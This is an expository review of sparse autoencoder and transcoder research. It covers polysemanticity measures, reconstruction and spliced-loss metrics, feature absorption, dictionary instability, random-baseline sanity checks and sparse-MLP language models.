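### Do latents still mix concepts?

Later studies have looked for polysemanticity that remains in SAE latents. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with text labelled by part of speech, news topic and other concepts. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how much the lists overlapped. With four parts of speech, about 38 per cent of the listed units were on all four lists when the units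 were the model's own. The figure was about 18 per cent for a dictionary of roughly 16,000 latents, and lower still for one of 65,000.

The model's own units in this comparison were coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so we have less reason to expect monosemanticity from its coordinates than from neurons, and the comparison may overstate the SAEs' advantage. On the other hand, a shared latent isn't necessarily polysemantic, since a latent for legal text would be active on both nouns and verbs.

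Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how well a unit's activation separates the concepts. The score is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all:

| Units | Part of speech | News topic | Emotion | Encyclopedia category | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
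| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The improvement is consistent, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a unit is monosemantic. A neuron that responded to four unrelated features, each at a different activation level, would score 1. A unit whose activations all come from a single concept also automatically scores 1, which raises the scores of latents that are rarely active.

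Intervening on latents gives more direct evidence that concepts share them. Fereidouni and colleagues set the latents most active on one part of speech to zero and measured how well the model could still label words. In the larger dictionary, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points both for that part of speech and for the others, so the model evidently used these latents for all of them. A gentler intervention weakened each activation only to the extent that its strength was typical of the target. This was more selective but still affected the other parts of speech, lowering accuracy by 58 points for the target and 28 for the others. Parts of speech were the hardest concepts to separate. For news topics, the gentler intervention lowered accuracy by 62 points for the target and only 2 for the rest.

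### The test with ambiguous words

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether latents distinguish different meanings of the same word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. The SAE is correct on a same-meaning pair if the same latent is most active on the word in both sentences, and on a different-meaning pair if the most active latents differ. An SAE whose most active latent didn't depend on the word's meaning would be correct half the time.

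For SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with the expansion factor up to about 64 and then levelled off. Publicly available SAEs did worse than the 2023 ratings might suggest. One for GPT-2 small scored 66 per cent. It used the same latent for 94 per cent of same-meaning pairs, but also for 62 per cent of different-meaning pairs. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

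These results are weaker evidence of polysemanticity than they look. A latent that responds to the word "space" in any sense fails the test, but like a neuron that responds to "bank", it may not be mixing unrelated features. Most of the experiments used the fourth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, but the SAEs separated meanings better from about the sixth layer onward. The levelling-off at an expansion factor of 64 could therefore reflect how far the model has distinguished a word's meanings by the fourth layer, rather than a limit on wider dictionaries. Minegishi and colleagues also trained most of these SAEs on sentences from the test's own dataset, which is far less varied than general text and so may have fewer features for extra latents to represent.

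In the same study, ReLU with an L1 penalty had a higher F1 score than JumpReLU, and JumpReLU had a higher one than TopK, even though the newer methods were designed to reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity. The F1 score combines how often same-meaning pairs share a latent with how often pairs that share a latent have the same meaning. An SAE that gave every word one latent, whatever its meaning, would score 0.67, while the SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.60. The SAEs were also unusually dense, with 531 latents active on average in the ReLU version. The ranking is a reason not to judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity alone, but it doesn't show that TopK produces less monosemantic latents at the sparsity researchers normally use.

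### The most active latents are the least clean

Most measurements weight every latent in a dictionary equally, although some are far more active than others. Suppose four latents have activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1 on a token, and only the most active one is polysemantic. Three quarters of the latents are monosemantic, but the polysemantic one accounts for 60 per cent of the activation.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation. They examined hundreds of SAEs from several model families and found that the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. Bricken and colleagues could not have seen this in their ratings, because they sampled latents without regard to activity.

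How much this matters depends on the SAE. The ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on a token, but for more than 30 per cent in some SAEs. Dominance also tended to be higher in sparser SAEs. For GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found this pattern in 17 of 18 combinations of SAE width and design. They raise the possibility that a stricter limit on active latents sometimes concentrates activations in a few dominant latents instead of breaking them into finer parts.

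### Why training leaves some latents mixed

Better training may not remove all of this mixing, because a mixed latent can be the best solution to an SAE's training objective. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) analyse the conflict between having few active latents, low reconstruction error and monosemantic latents. They prove that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and reconstruction error. How much it worsens that combination depends largely on how often features occur together.

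For example, suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1. They occur together on 10 per cent of tokens, A occurs alone on 1 per cent, and B occurs alone on 1 per cent.

| Latents | Average number active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One for A, one for B | 0.22 | 0 |
| One for A only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One for A and B together | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If there is room for only one latent, the mixed one is better on both counts. Even when there is room for two, an L1 penalty can favour mixing, because on a token with both features the two pure latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent halfway between them has an activation of only 1.41.

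The hedging that Chanin and colleagues found has the same cause. Mencattini and colleagues measure such mixing as $1 - \cos^2$ of the angle between a latent's direction and that of the nearest true feature. A pure latent scores 0 and a latent halfway between two features scores 0.5. The hedging latent that included about a quarter of a second feature would score about 0.06, so a latent can be impure by this measure and still be easy to describe.

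The measure requires a list of the true features, which exists only for artificial data. For real models, Mencattini and colleagues worked out how any valid measure of polysemanticity should change with sparsity and reconstruction error, then tested the common measures against that prediction on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly passed. AutoInterp, one of the most resource-intensive, did worse than much simpler measures. The test relies on a theory of how SAEs ought to behave, so the failure doesn't make AutoInterp scores meaningless, but it is a reason to doubt that a small difference in score between two dictionaries reflects a difference in how monosemantic they are.

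## What does a learned dictionary miss or distort?

Every dictionary leaves out part of the activity it describes, and some of its latents don't mean what they seem to mean. These flaws make the description imperfect but don't worsen the language model's predictions, because training a dictionary doesn't change the model. The omitted activity is fairly easy to measure, but misleading latents are harder to detect because they often score well.

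### How much the reconstruction leaves out

Reconstruction error, the mean squared error between a model's activations and the dictionary's reconstruction, depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error from always guessing the mean activations. The explained variance is one minus this normalised error. For example, if guessing the mean gives an error of 200 and the dictionary's error is 30, the normalised error is 0.15 and the explained variance is 0.85.

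Recent SAEs for open models reach about this level. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 32 and 160 active latents. These explained 85 and 89 per cent of the variance at two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and just over 80 per cent at a layer of Llama 3 8B.

Wider dictionaries leave out less, but perhaps never nothing. For dictionaries trained on GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives a formula for the normalised error with $n$ latents, $K$ of them active:

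$$e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln K\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln K\ln n}\;+\;e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln K}$$

The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so adding latents cannot reduce it. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.34 for 131,072 latents, 0.23 for 16 million and 0.18 for infinitely many. The last is an extrapolation far beyond the data, but the formula fitted much better with the second term than without it. The researchers suggest that some of the activity may be unstructured noise or have a structure that sparse latents cannot describe.

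Reconstruction error counts all mistakes of the same size equally, although some affect the model's predictions far more than others. In the paper on GPT-4, for example, TopK dictionaries disturbed predictions less than other types with the same reconstruction error.

### What a spliced loss is worth in compute

Spliced loss directly measures how the dictionary's reconstruction affects the language model's predictions. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace one layer's activations with the reconstruction, run the later layers on the result, and record the next-token loss.

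A raw loss is hard to judge, so Bricken and colleagues compared it with the loss when the activations are all set to zero. The share of the loss that the dictionary recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

This scale is reasonable for one MLP layer, since the residual stream still carries information past it. But setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the model has computed up to that point, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

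Another way to measure the damage from splicing in a dictionary is to calculate how much less training compute would give the same loss. Suppose that in a family of language models, each tenfold increase in training compute divides the loss by 1.1. Models trained with 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute then have losses of 2.42, 2.20 and 2.00. If splicing a dictionary into the largest model raises its loss from 2.00 to 2.20, it predicts text only as well as the model trained with 100 units, or 10 per cent of the compute. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 13.1, the same dictionary recovers $(13.1-2.2)/(13.1-2.0)$, or 98.2 per cent, of the loss.

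These losses are invented, but both results match the published ones for a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. By the older measure, that dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. Yet when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

The two figures differ so much because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the training compute, the equivalent share of compute is $(L_{\text{original}}/L_{\text{spliced}})^{1/\alpha}$. In the example $\alpha$ is about 0.041, so the exponent $1/\alpha$ is about 24. If splicing raised the loss by half as much, to 2.10, the equivalent share would still be only 31 per cent.

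The comparison doesn't mean that the spliced model behaves like a smaller one in other respects, since the two may fail on different texts. It also covers a dictionary at only one layer, and splicing one in at every layer would probably do more damage.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. With the same number of active latents, replacing an MLP layer's output with a transcoder's prediction raised the model's loss more than replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction. A transcoder has the harder task, because an SAE receives as input the output it has to reproduce. The researchers also mention Gemma 2's gated MLPs and possible errors in their implementation as explanations.

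Researchers often avoid this damage by adding the part of the activations that the dictionary misses back to its output. The model then behaves exactly as it did without the dictionary, and researchers can still intervene on single latents. But the added part's contribution to a prediction remains unexplained.

### Latents that stop firing where they should

Latents can also mislead when reconstruction is accurate. As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a small "l". To detect such pairs, they trained a classifier for "starts with L" on the single best latent and then on the best two. For splits like this one, adding the second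 latent raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.05 to 0.1. Splitting does little harm, since both latents are easy to recognise and a researcher can treat them as a pair.

Absorption is more harmful. In a dictionary from *Gemma Scope*, one latent appeared to mean "starts with S" and detected that feature with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the feature.

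Chanin and colleagues checked that the model relied on this contribution. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

This happens because of the pressure towards sparsity. In one toy experiment, a general feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs, and a specific feature on 5 per cent, always together with the general one. If each feature has its own latent, an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. But if the specific latent's direction includes both features, the general latent can be inactive whenever the specific one is active, which lowers the average to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. The toy SAE learned this combined direction,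 although it had enough latents to represent each feature separately. When the features occurred independently, it learned them all correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so adding latents reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where none of the main latents activate and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

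Absorption is almost invisible to someone who reads only the examples that activate a latent. Every text that activates the "starts with S" latent starts with S, so the latent looks monosemantic. A reader can find the gap only by searching for texts that should have activated the latent but didn't. A researcher who used a latent with gaps like this to monitor a model for deception could miss cases for no apparent reason.

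### Do two dictionaries find the same latents?

If an SAE recovered a model's features, training it again from a different random start should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

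Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but some were quite clear. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar latent in the other SAE activated on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. One dictionary can therefore lack interpretable latents that another contains.

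Part of the instability comes from design choices. Earlier studies found that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90 per cent of their latents, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU with an L1 penalty gives more stable latents than TopK, even at the same sparsity. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents or letting more of them be active reduced it.

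A more recent reply is that the unstable latents matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new SAE. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The unstable latents had weak individual effects and responded mostly to rare details of wording or spelling.

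Groups of unstable latents covered the same few dimensions in every SAE but divided them differently, so these latents were not just noise. In a plane, for example, one SAE might learn the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ while another learns $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. No latent in the first closely matches one in the second, yet both pairs span the same plane. This is more reassuring for someone who wants the main causes of a prediction than for someone who wants a complete list of a model's features, since the dictionaries disagree about the rare ones.

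Dictionaries of different sizes also differ in what they capture. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, while others improved it when added, so they carried information it had lacked.

The latents of large dictionaries are often compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first and found that many latents broke down into combinations of others. In an earlier demonstration of the method, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Since small dictionaries are incomplete, Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task, unless some other method finds better units.

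### When too few latents may be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct number of active latents and that most public SAEs use too few. Researchers usually treat this number as a matter of preference, with fewer latents giving simpler explanations and more giving better reconstruction.

The main toy model has 50 features with perpendicular directions, and an average of 11 features are present at a time. An SAE with 11 active latents learned all 50 correctly. With only 5 active latents, every latent mixed its own feature with a positive amount of each feature that tended to occur with it and a negative amount of each feature that tended not to. In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry includes a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

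This is also hedging, but it is caused by a limit on active latents rather than a shortage of latents. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the true directions, held to the same 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. In a smaller version of the experiment, training that started from the correct solution still moved away from it.

This undermines the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which favors the one with the lowest error for a given number of active latents. When that number is too low, a perfect dictionary would lose that comparison. Allowing too many active latents also produced mixtures in the toy model, but many latents remained correct.

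The right number of active latents for a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs that latents are mixing features. Mixed latents tend to include the same features, which makes their decoder vectors more alike. The average similarity between decoder vectors should therefore be lowest near the right number, and in the toy model it was. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best when around 200 were active in the SAE, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active.

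Similarity helps identify dictionaries that are too sparse, but it is less precise about the best number of active latents. For one layer of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range, and the researchers recommend it mainly for ruling out numbers that are clearly too low. Some latents may also need a higher threshold than others. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, coped much better than a TopK variant when many latents were active. The best number also depends on the test. In *Gemma Scope*, the dictionaries with the cleanest first-letter latents had 25 to 100 active latents, and the study of GPT-4 dictionaries found that allowing more active latents made the latents harder to explain through patterns of tokens.

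In the toy model, the SAE learned correct latents when training started with too many active latents and slowly reduced them to the right number. It did not when training started with too few, because it kept many of the mixtures it had learned early.

### Dictionaries with random parts

If dictionaries can fail in so many ways, a good score on the standard tests may not mean much. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data that had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, with 20 active at a time, to match the data.

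When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs found almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, applies TopK's limit on active units across a batch of tokens rather than to each token. It had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43 per cent and the other designs found 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

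The task was unusually hard. By the rule from compressed sensing, recovering 20 of 3,200 features takes on the order of $20\ln(160)$, or about 100 dimensions, and the task had no more than that. By the same rule, Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, with 2,304 dimensions, has more than enough room for 73,728 features with 160 active at a time. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions were recoverable, so the other designs' good reconstruction scores were misleading.

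In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features, and also found that reconstruction was a poor guide to whether latents matched features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark, BatchTopK with 20 active latents explained 80 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.32. Increasing the number of active latents to 100 raised this similarity to 0.49. The same change raised it from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK.

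Proposed fixes have not solved the problem on these data. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, had the lowest similarity of the four designs, at 0.31 and 0.38. Matching pursuit, a slower and more powerful encoder, improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between features without learning the features themselves. Bricken and colleagues had a similar concern in 2023, when they chose SAEs over stronger methods.

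Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. A frozen encoder keeps its random in-vectors, so training can change each latent's threshold but not what it responds to. A soft-frozen decoder's directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

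The researchers compared them on several tests. In the probing test, a classifier uses one latent to detect a concept, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, they replace some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents:

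| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 on AutoInterp, and those with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, and that the standard tests cannot show whether an SAE has learned meaningful latents.

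Across two models and three layers, with three runs of each SAE, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong a word. The gaps are still uncomfortably small, given that the baselines use random vectors. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance, which may explain why random directions do so well at probing.

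The soft-frozen decoder, which gives the most striking results, is also much less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 would reflect substantial learning. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity to about 0.31. With the tighter limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing and editing scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68.

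Both frozen-decoder variants have a fully trained encoder, which determines the texts that activate each latent. Their high AutoInterp scores are therefore less surprising, because that test depends on which texts activate a latent and not on the latent's direction. The frozen encoder is the better control for interpretability, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. Training evidently does make latents easier to interpret, but the experiment raises doubt about whether their directions are the ones the model uses.

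Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that researchers proposing a new SAE design also train the three baselines and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each test. They did not test transcoders.

### Can latents beat an ordinary classifier?

A practical way to test a dictionary is to see whether it helps with a task that has a known answer, such as probing. A researcher can train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on the model's raw activations to predict the labels of texts, such as whether a statement is true or false. If the dictionary's latents correspond to the model's features, a classifier that uses a few latents might do better than one that uses raw activations, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable.

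*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary supervised classifiers on more than 100 tasks, mainly using *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, and found that the SAEs did worse. Similarly, Chanin and colleagues found that no dictionary's best latents matched logistic regression at identifying first letters.

SAEs seemed to have an advantage when the classifier could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in a text, rather than only its activation on the last token. But logistic regression on the last token is a weak baseline for that comparison, because it uses less of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added a classifier that learns which tokens' raw activations to attend to, and the SAEs' advantage shrank.

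Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that one such study, by Jack Gallifant and colleagues, compared latents with raw activations from the last token only. The studies also differ in models, choice of latents and classifiers, so the survey doesn't treat their results as contradictory. It calls for a comparison that holds the model, data and labels fixed while varying the other choices.

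The negative results have changed how researchers evaluate dictionaries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests, originally measured probing on five datasets. The maintainers of *SAEBench* have since added a version based on the tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). But more tests may not settle small differences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the existing benchmarks on language models too noisy to distinguish better designs from worse ones.

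When a researcher knows what to look for and has labelled examples, the evidence favours training a classifier over relying on a dictionary latent. Losing to logistic regression counts less against dictionaries than it may seem to, however. A classifier with enough labels should be hard to beat, because raw activations include the information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Probing tasks also don't measure a dictionary's ability to suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, which a classifier can't do because it finds only what its labels describe.

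## What happens when a wide layer may use only a few neurons at a time?

Neurons become much easier to describe when a wide MLP layer may use only a few of them on each token. This is the main finding of *Sparse Transformer*, in which Korznikov and colleagues trained small language models with such layers. Researchers can also check a dictionary's latents against these neurons, which provide a list of the model's own units that research on dictionaries has lacked.

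### One extra step in the layer

The layer is an ordinary ReLU layer with one extra step, the same TopK limit that some SAEs place on their latents:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

In the three-neuron example near the start, the activations were 2, 0 and 1, and the layer added $(1, 1)$ to the residual stream. With $K = 1$, only the first neuron, whose out-vector is $(0, 1)$, would stay active, and the layer would add $(0, 2)$.

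The models have five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained on about 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Korznikov and colleagues trained one model for every combination of seven width multipliers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and five limits ($K$ = 8, 16, 32, 64 or none). All 35 had the same random seed and saw the text in the same order. Most experiments use the model with width multiplier 32 and $K = 8$. Each of its layers has 8,192 neurons, and one in 1,024 is active on any token.

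### Width with and without the limit

Korznikov and colleagues compared this model with three dense ones, meaning models with no limit on active neurons:

| Width multiplier | $K$ | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 4 | none | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 32 | none | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Increasing a dense layer's width multiplier from 4 to 32 raises the score by 0.06, but the intervals overlap. Limiting the wide layer to eight active neurons at a time raises the score by another 0.20, and the intervals do not overlap. Guessing scores 0.5, so the sparse model beats chance by more than twice as much as the equally wide dense model.

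The dense model with a multiplier of 4 has about the same loss as the sparse model. Getting the cleaner neurons without increasing the loss therefore takes eight times as many neurons per layer, 8,192 instead of 1,024.

The table has no score for a narrow layer with a limit, such as a multiplier of 4 with $K = 8$, although Korznikov and colleagues trained that model. Without it, we can't tell whether width helps make the sparse model's neurons clean or only makes up for the loss in performance. I expect it does both, because an average neuron in the narrow layer would be active on one token in 128, eight times as often as in the wide layer.

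The researchers also read examples for 20 randomly chosen neurons and matched each one to a specific concept, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the words "from then on". The examples include weak activations, which matter because SoLU's neurons were mixed at that level. One neuron responds most strongly to "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson". At about a tenth of its maximum, it also responds to "that" in "learned that", which is close in meaning. A neuron for the colon or dash that introduces something surprising is less consistent, and its weakest activations include "it" and "in" in sentences that have little in common.

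### How much width makes up for the limit

Across the 35 models, a simple formula approximates the loss for a width multiplier $M$ and a limit $K$:

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6 per cent, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by about 1 per cent. Suppose a designer tightens the limit from $K = 64$ to $K = 8$. The last factor grows by $8^{0.015}$, or about 3 per cent. To cancel this, the width must grow by a factor $r$ with $r^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$, so

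$$r = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

The exponents are uncertain, and the extremes of their 95 per cent intervals give factors between 1.9 and 3.0.

The formula also roughly explains why the sparse model needs eight times the width of the dense one. If all 1,024 neurons in the dense layer count as active, reducing the number of active neurons to 8 multiplies the required width by $128^{0.4}$, or about 7.

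The formula is a fair summary of these 35 models but a poor basis for predicting what a much larger one would need. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main sparse model, which actually had a loss of 1.466. The error is small, but it is more than half the difference that the formula predicts between $K = 64$ and $K = 8$ at that width. The formula also sets no lower limit on the loss, so it implies that a wide enough layer would predict every word perfectly, which is impossible.

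Some neurons also die in very wide, sparse layers, as latents do in SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues reset rarely active neurons every 1,000 steps, but 3.5 per cent of the main model's neurons still ended up dead, meaning active on fewer than one token in a million. With a width multiplier of 64, the dead share was 15.7 per cent for $K = 16$ and 22.9 per cent for $K = 8$. At $K = 8$, doubling the multiplier from 32 to 64 therefore added only about 60 per cent more live neurons.

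### Predictions from a dozen neurons

If neurons have clear meanings, a short list of them might explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning small sets of neurons that reproduce a prediction when all other neurons are set to zero. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only eleven of the model's 40,960 neurons preserves 96 per cent of that probability. Setting those eleven to zero instead cuts the probability to a fifth of its original value, while zeroing eleven random neurons barely changes it.

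The circuit is easy to follow. Early neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", others represent hunger and the named character, and late ones promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

Repeating the search on 15 more prompts gave 16 circuits in total. Of these, 15 kept at least 95 per cent of the probability with no more than 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. But a circuit can be sufficient and still leave out other neurons that support the same prediction. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons kept 96 per cent of the probability of "mirror", yet removing those three left 90 per cent of it.

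These circuits also leave out attention, which keeps working while the neurons are set to zero. The paper gives no circuit sizes for a dense model, so it doesn't show how much smaller the limit makes the circuits.

### Can a dictionary find neurons that are already known?

SAEs rely on the assumption that a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list. Apart from any constant terms, the sparse layer's output fits this assumption exactly, because it is always a sum of at most eight of 8,192 known out-vectors. If SAEs can recover a language model's units anywhere, they should do so here.

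Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer of the main model. Each had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, matching the layer's neurons. For each neuron's out-vector, they found the most similar latent direction, then averaged the cosine similarities over all neurons.

The average was 0.465 for the SAE (an angle of about 62 degrees) and 0.709 for the transcoder (about 45 degrees). For comparison, a dictionary of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.23. The transcoder was less accurate for the in-vectors, averaging 0.564.

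Both dictionaries reconstructed the layer's output well, with a normalised error of 0.038 for the SAE and 0.01 for the transcoder. These are far lower than the errors of the SAEs for Gemma and Llama described earlier. So an SAE can account for 96 per cent of the variance with directions that are, on average, far from the ones the model uses. This mismatch is unlikely to be due to too little information in the output. By the rule from compressed sensing, finding 8 active units among 8,192 takes on the order of $8\ln(1{,}024)$, or about 55 numbers, and the output has 256.

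A dictionary might recover some neurons almost perfectly and miss others, and an average would not show this. The average also counts every neuron equally, however rarely it is active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK SAEs missed most of the rare features in artificial data. The dictionaries here may have similarly missed rarely active neurons, which would lower both averages.

Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder did better because it has to reproduce the layer's computation. An SAE receives the layer's output and can use any directions that add up to it, whereas a transcoder receives only the layer's input, so it also has to learn which inputs activate which units. Fewer solutions meet that requirement.

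An obvious objection is that a transcoder is itself a wide layer with few active units, so it has an advantage in imitating one. The researchers tried to rule this out by changing the dictionaries' limits so that they no longer matched the layer's. These are the average similarities to the out-vectors, over three runs:

| Dictionary | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 |
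| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder did better every time, which shows that its advantage doesn't depend on an exact match. But the changes affect only which latents stay active, and every transcoder in the table still has one wide hidden layer that takes the same input as the original. The experiment is good evidence that transcoders are better at recovering a sparse layer when one exists. An ordinary dense layer may not contain one, and in *Gemma Scope*, where the layers were dense, transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did.

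### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

The same layer can show how polysemantic neurons arise. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it, and the dense layer's neurons mixed unrelated things. This dense layer is as wide as the layers of the dense model with the same loss. It imitated the original layer fairly accurately, with a normalised error of 0.078.

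To measure the mixing, the researchers recorded each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity that went with one sparse neuron. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of one dense neuron's activity.

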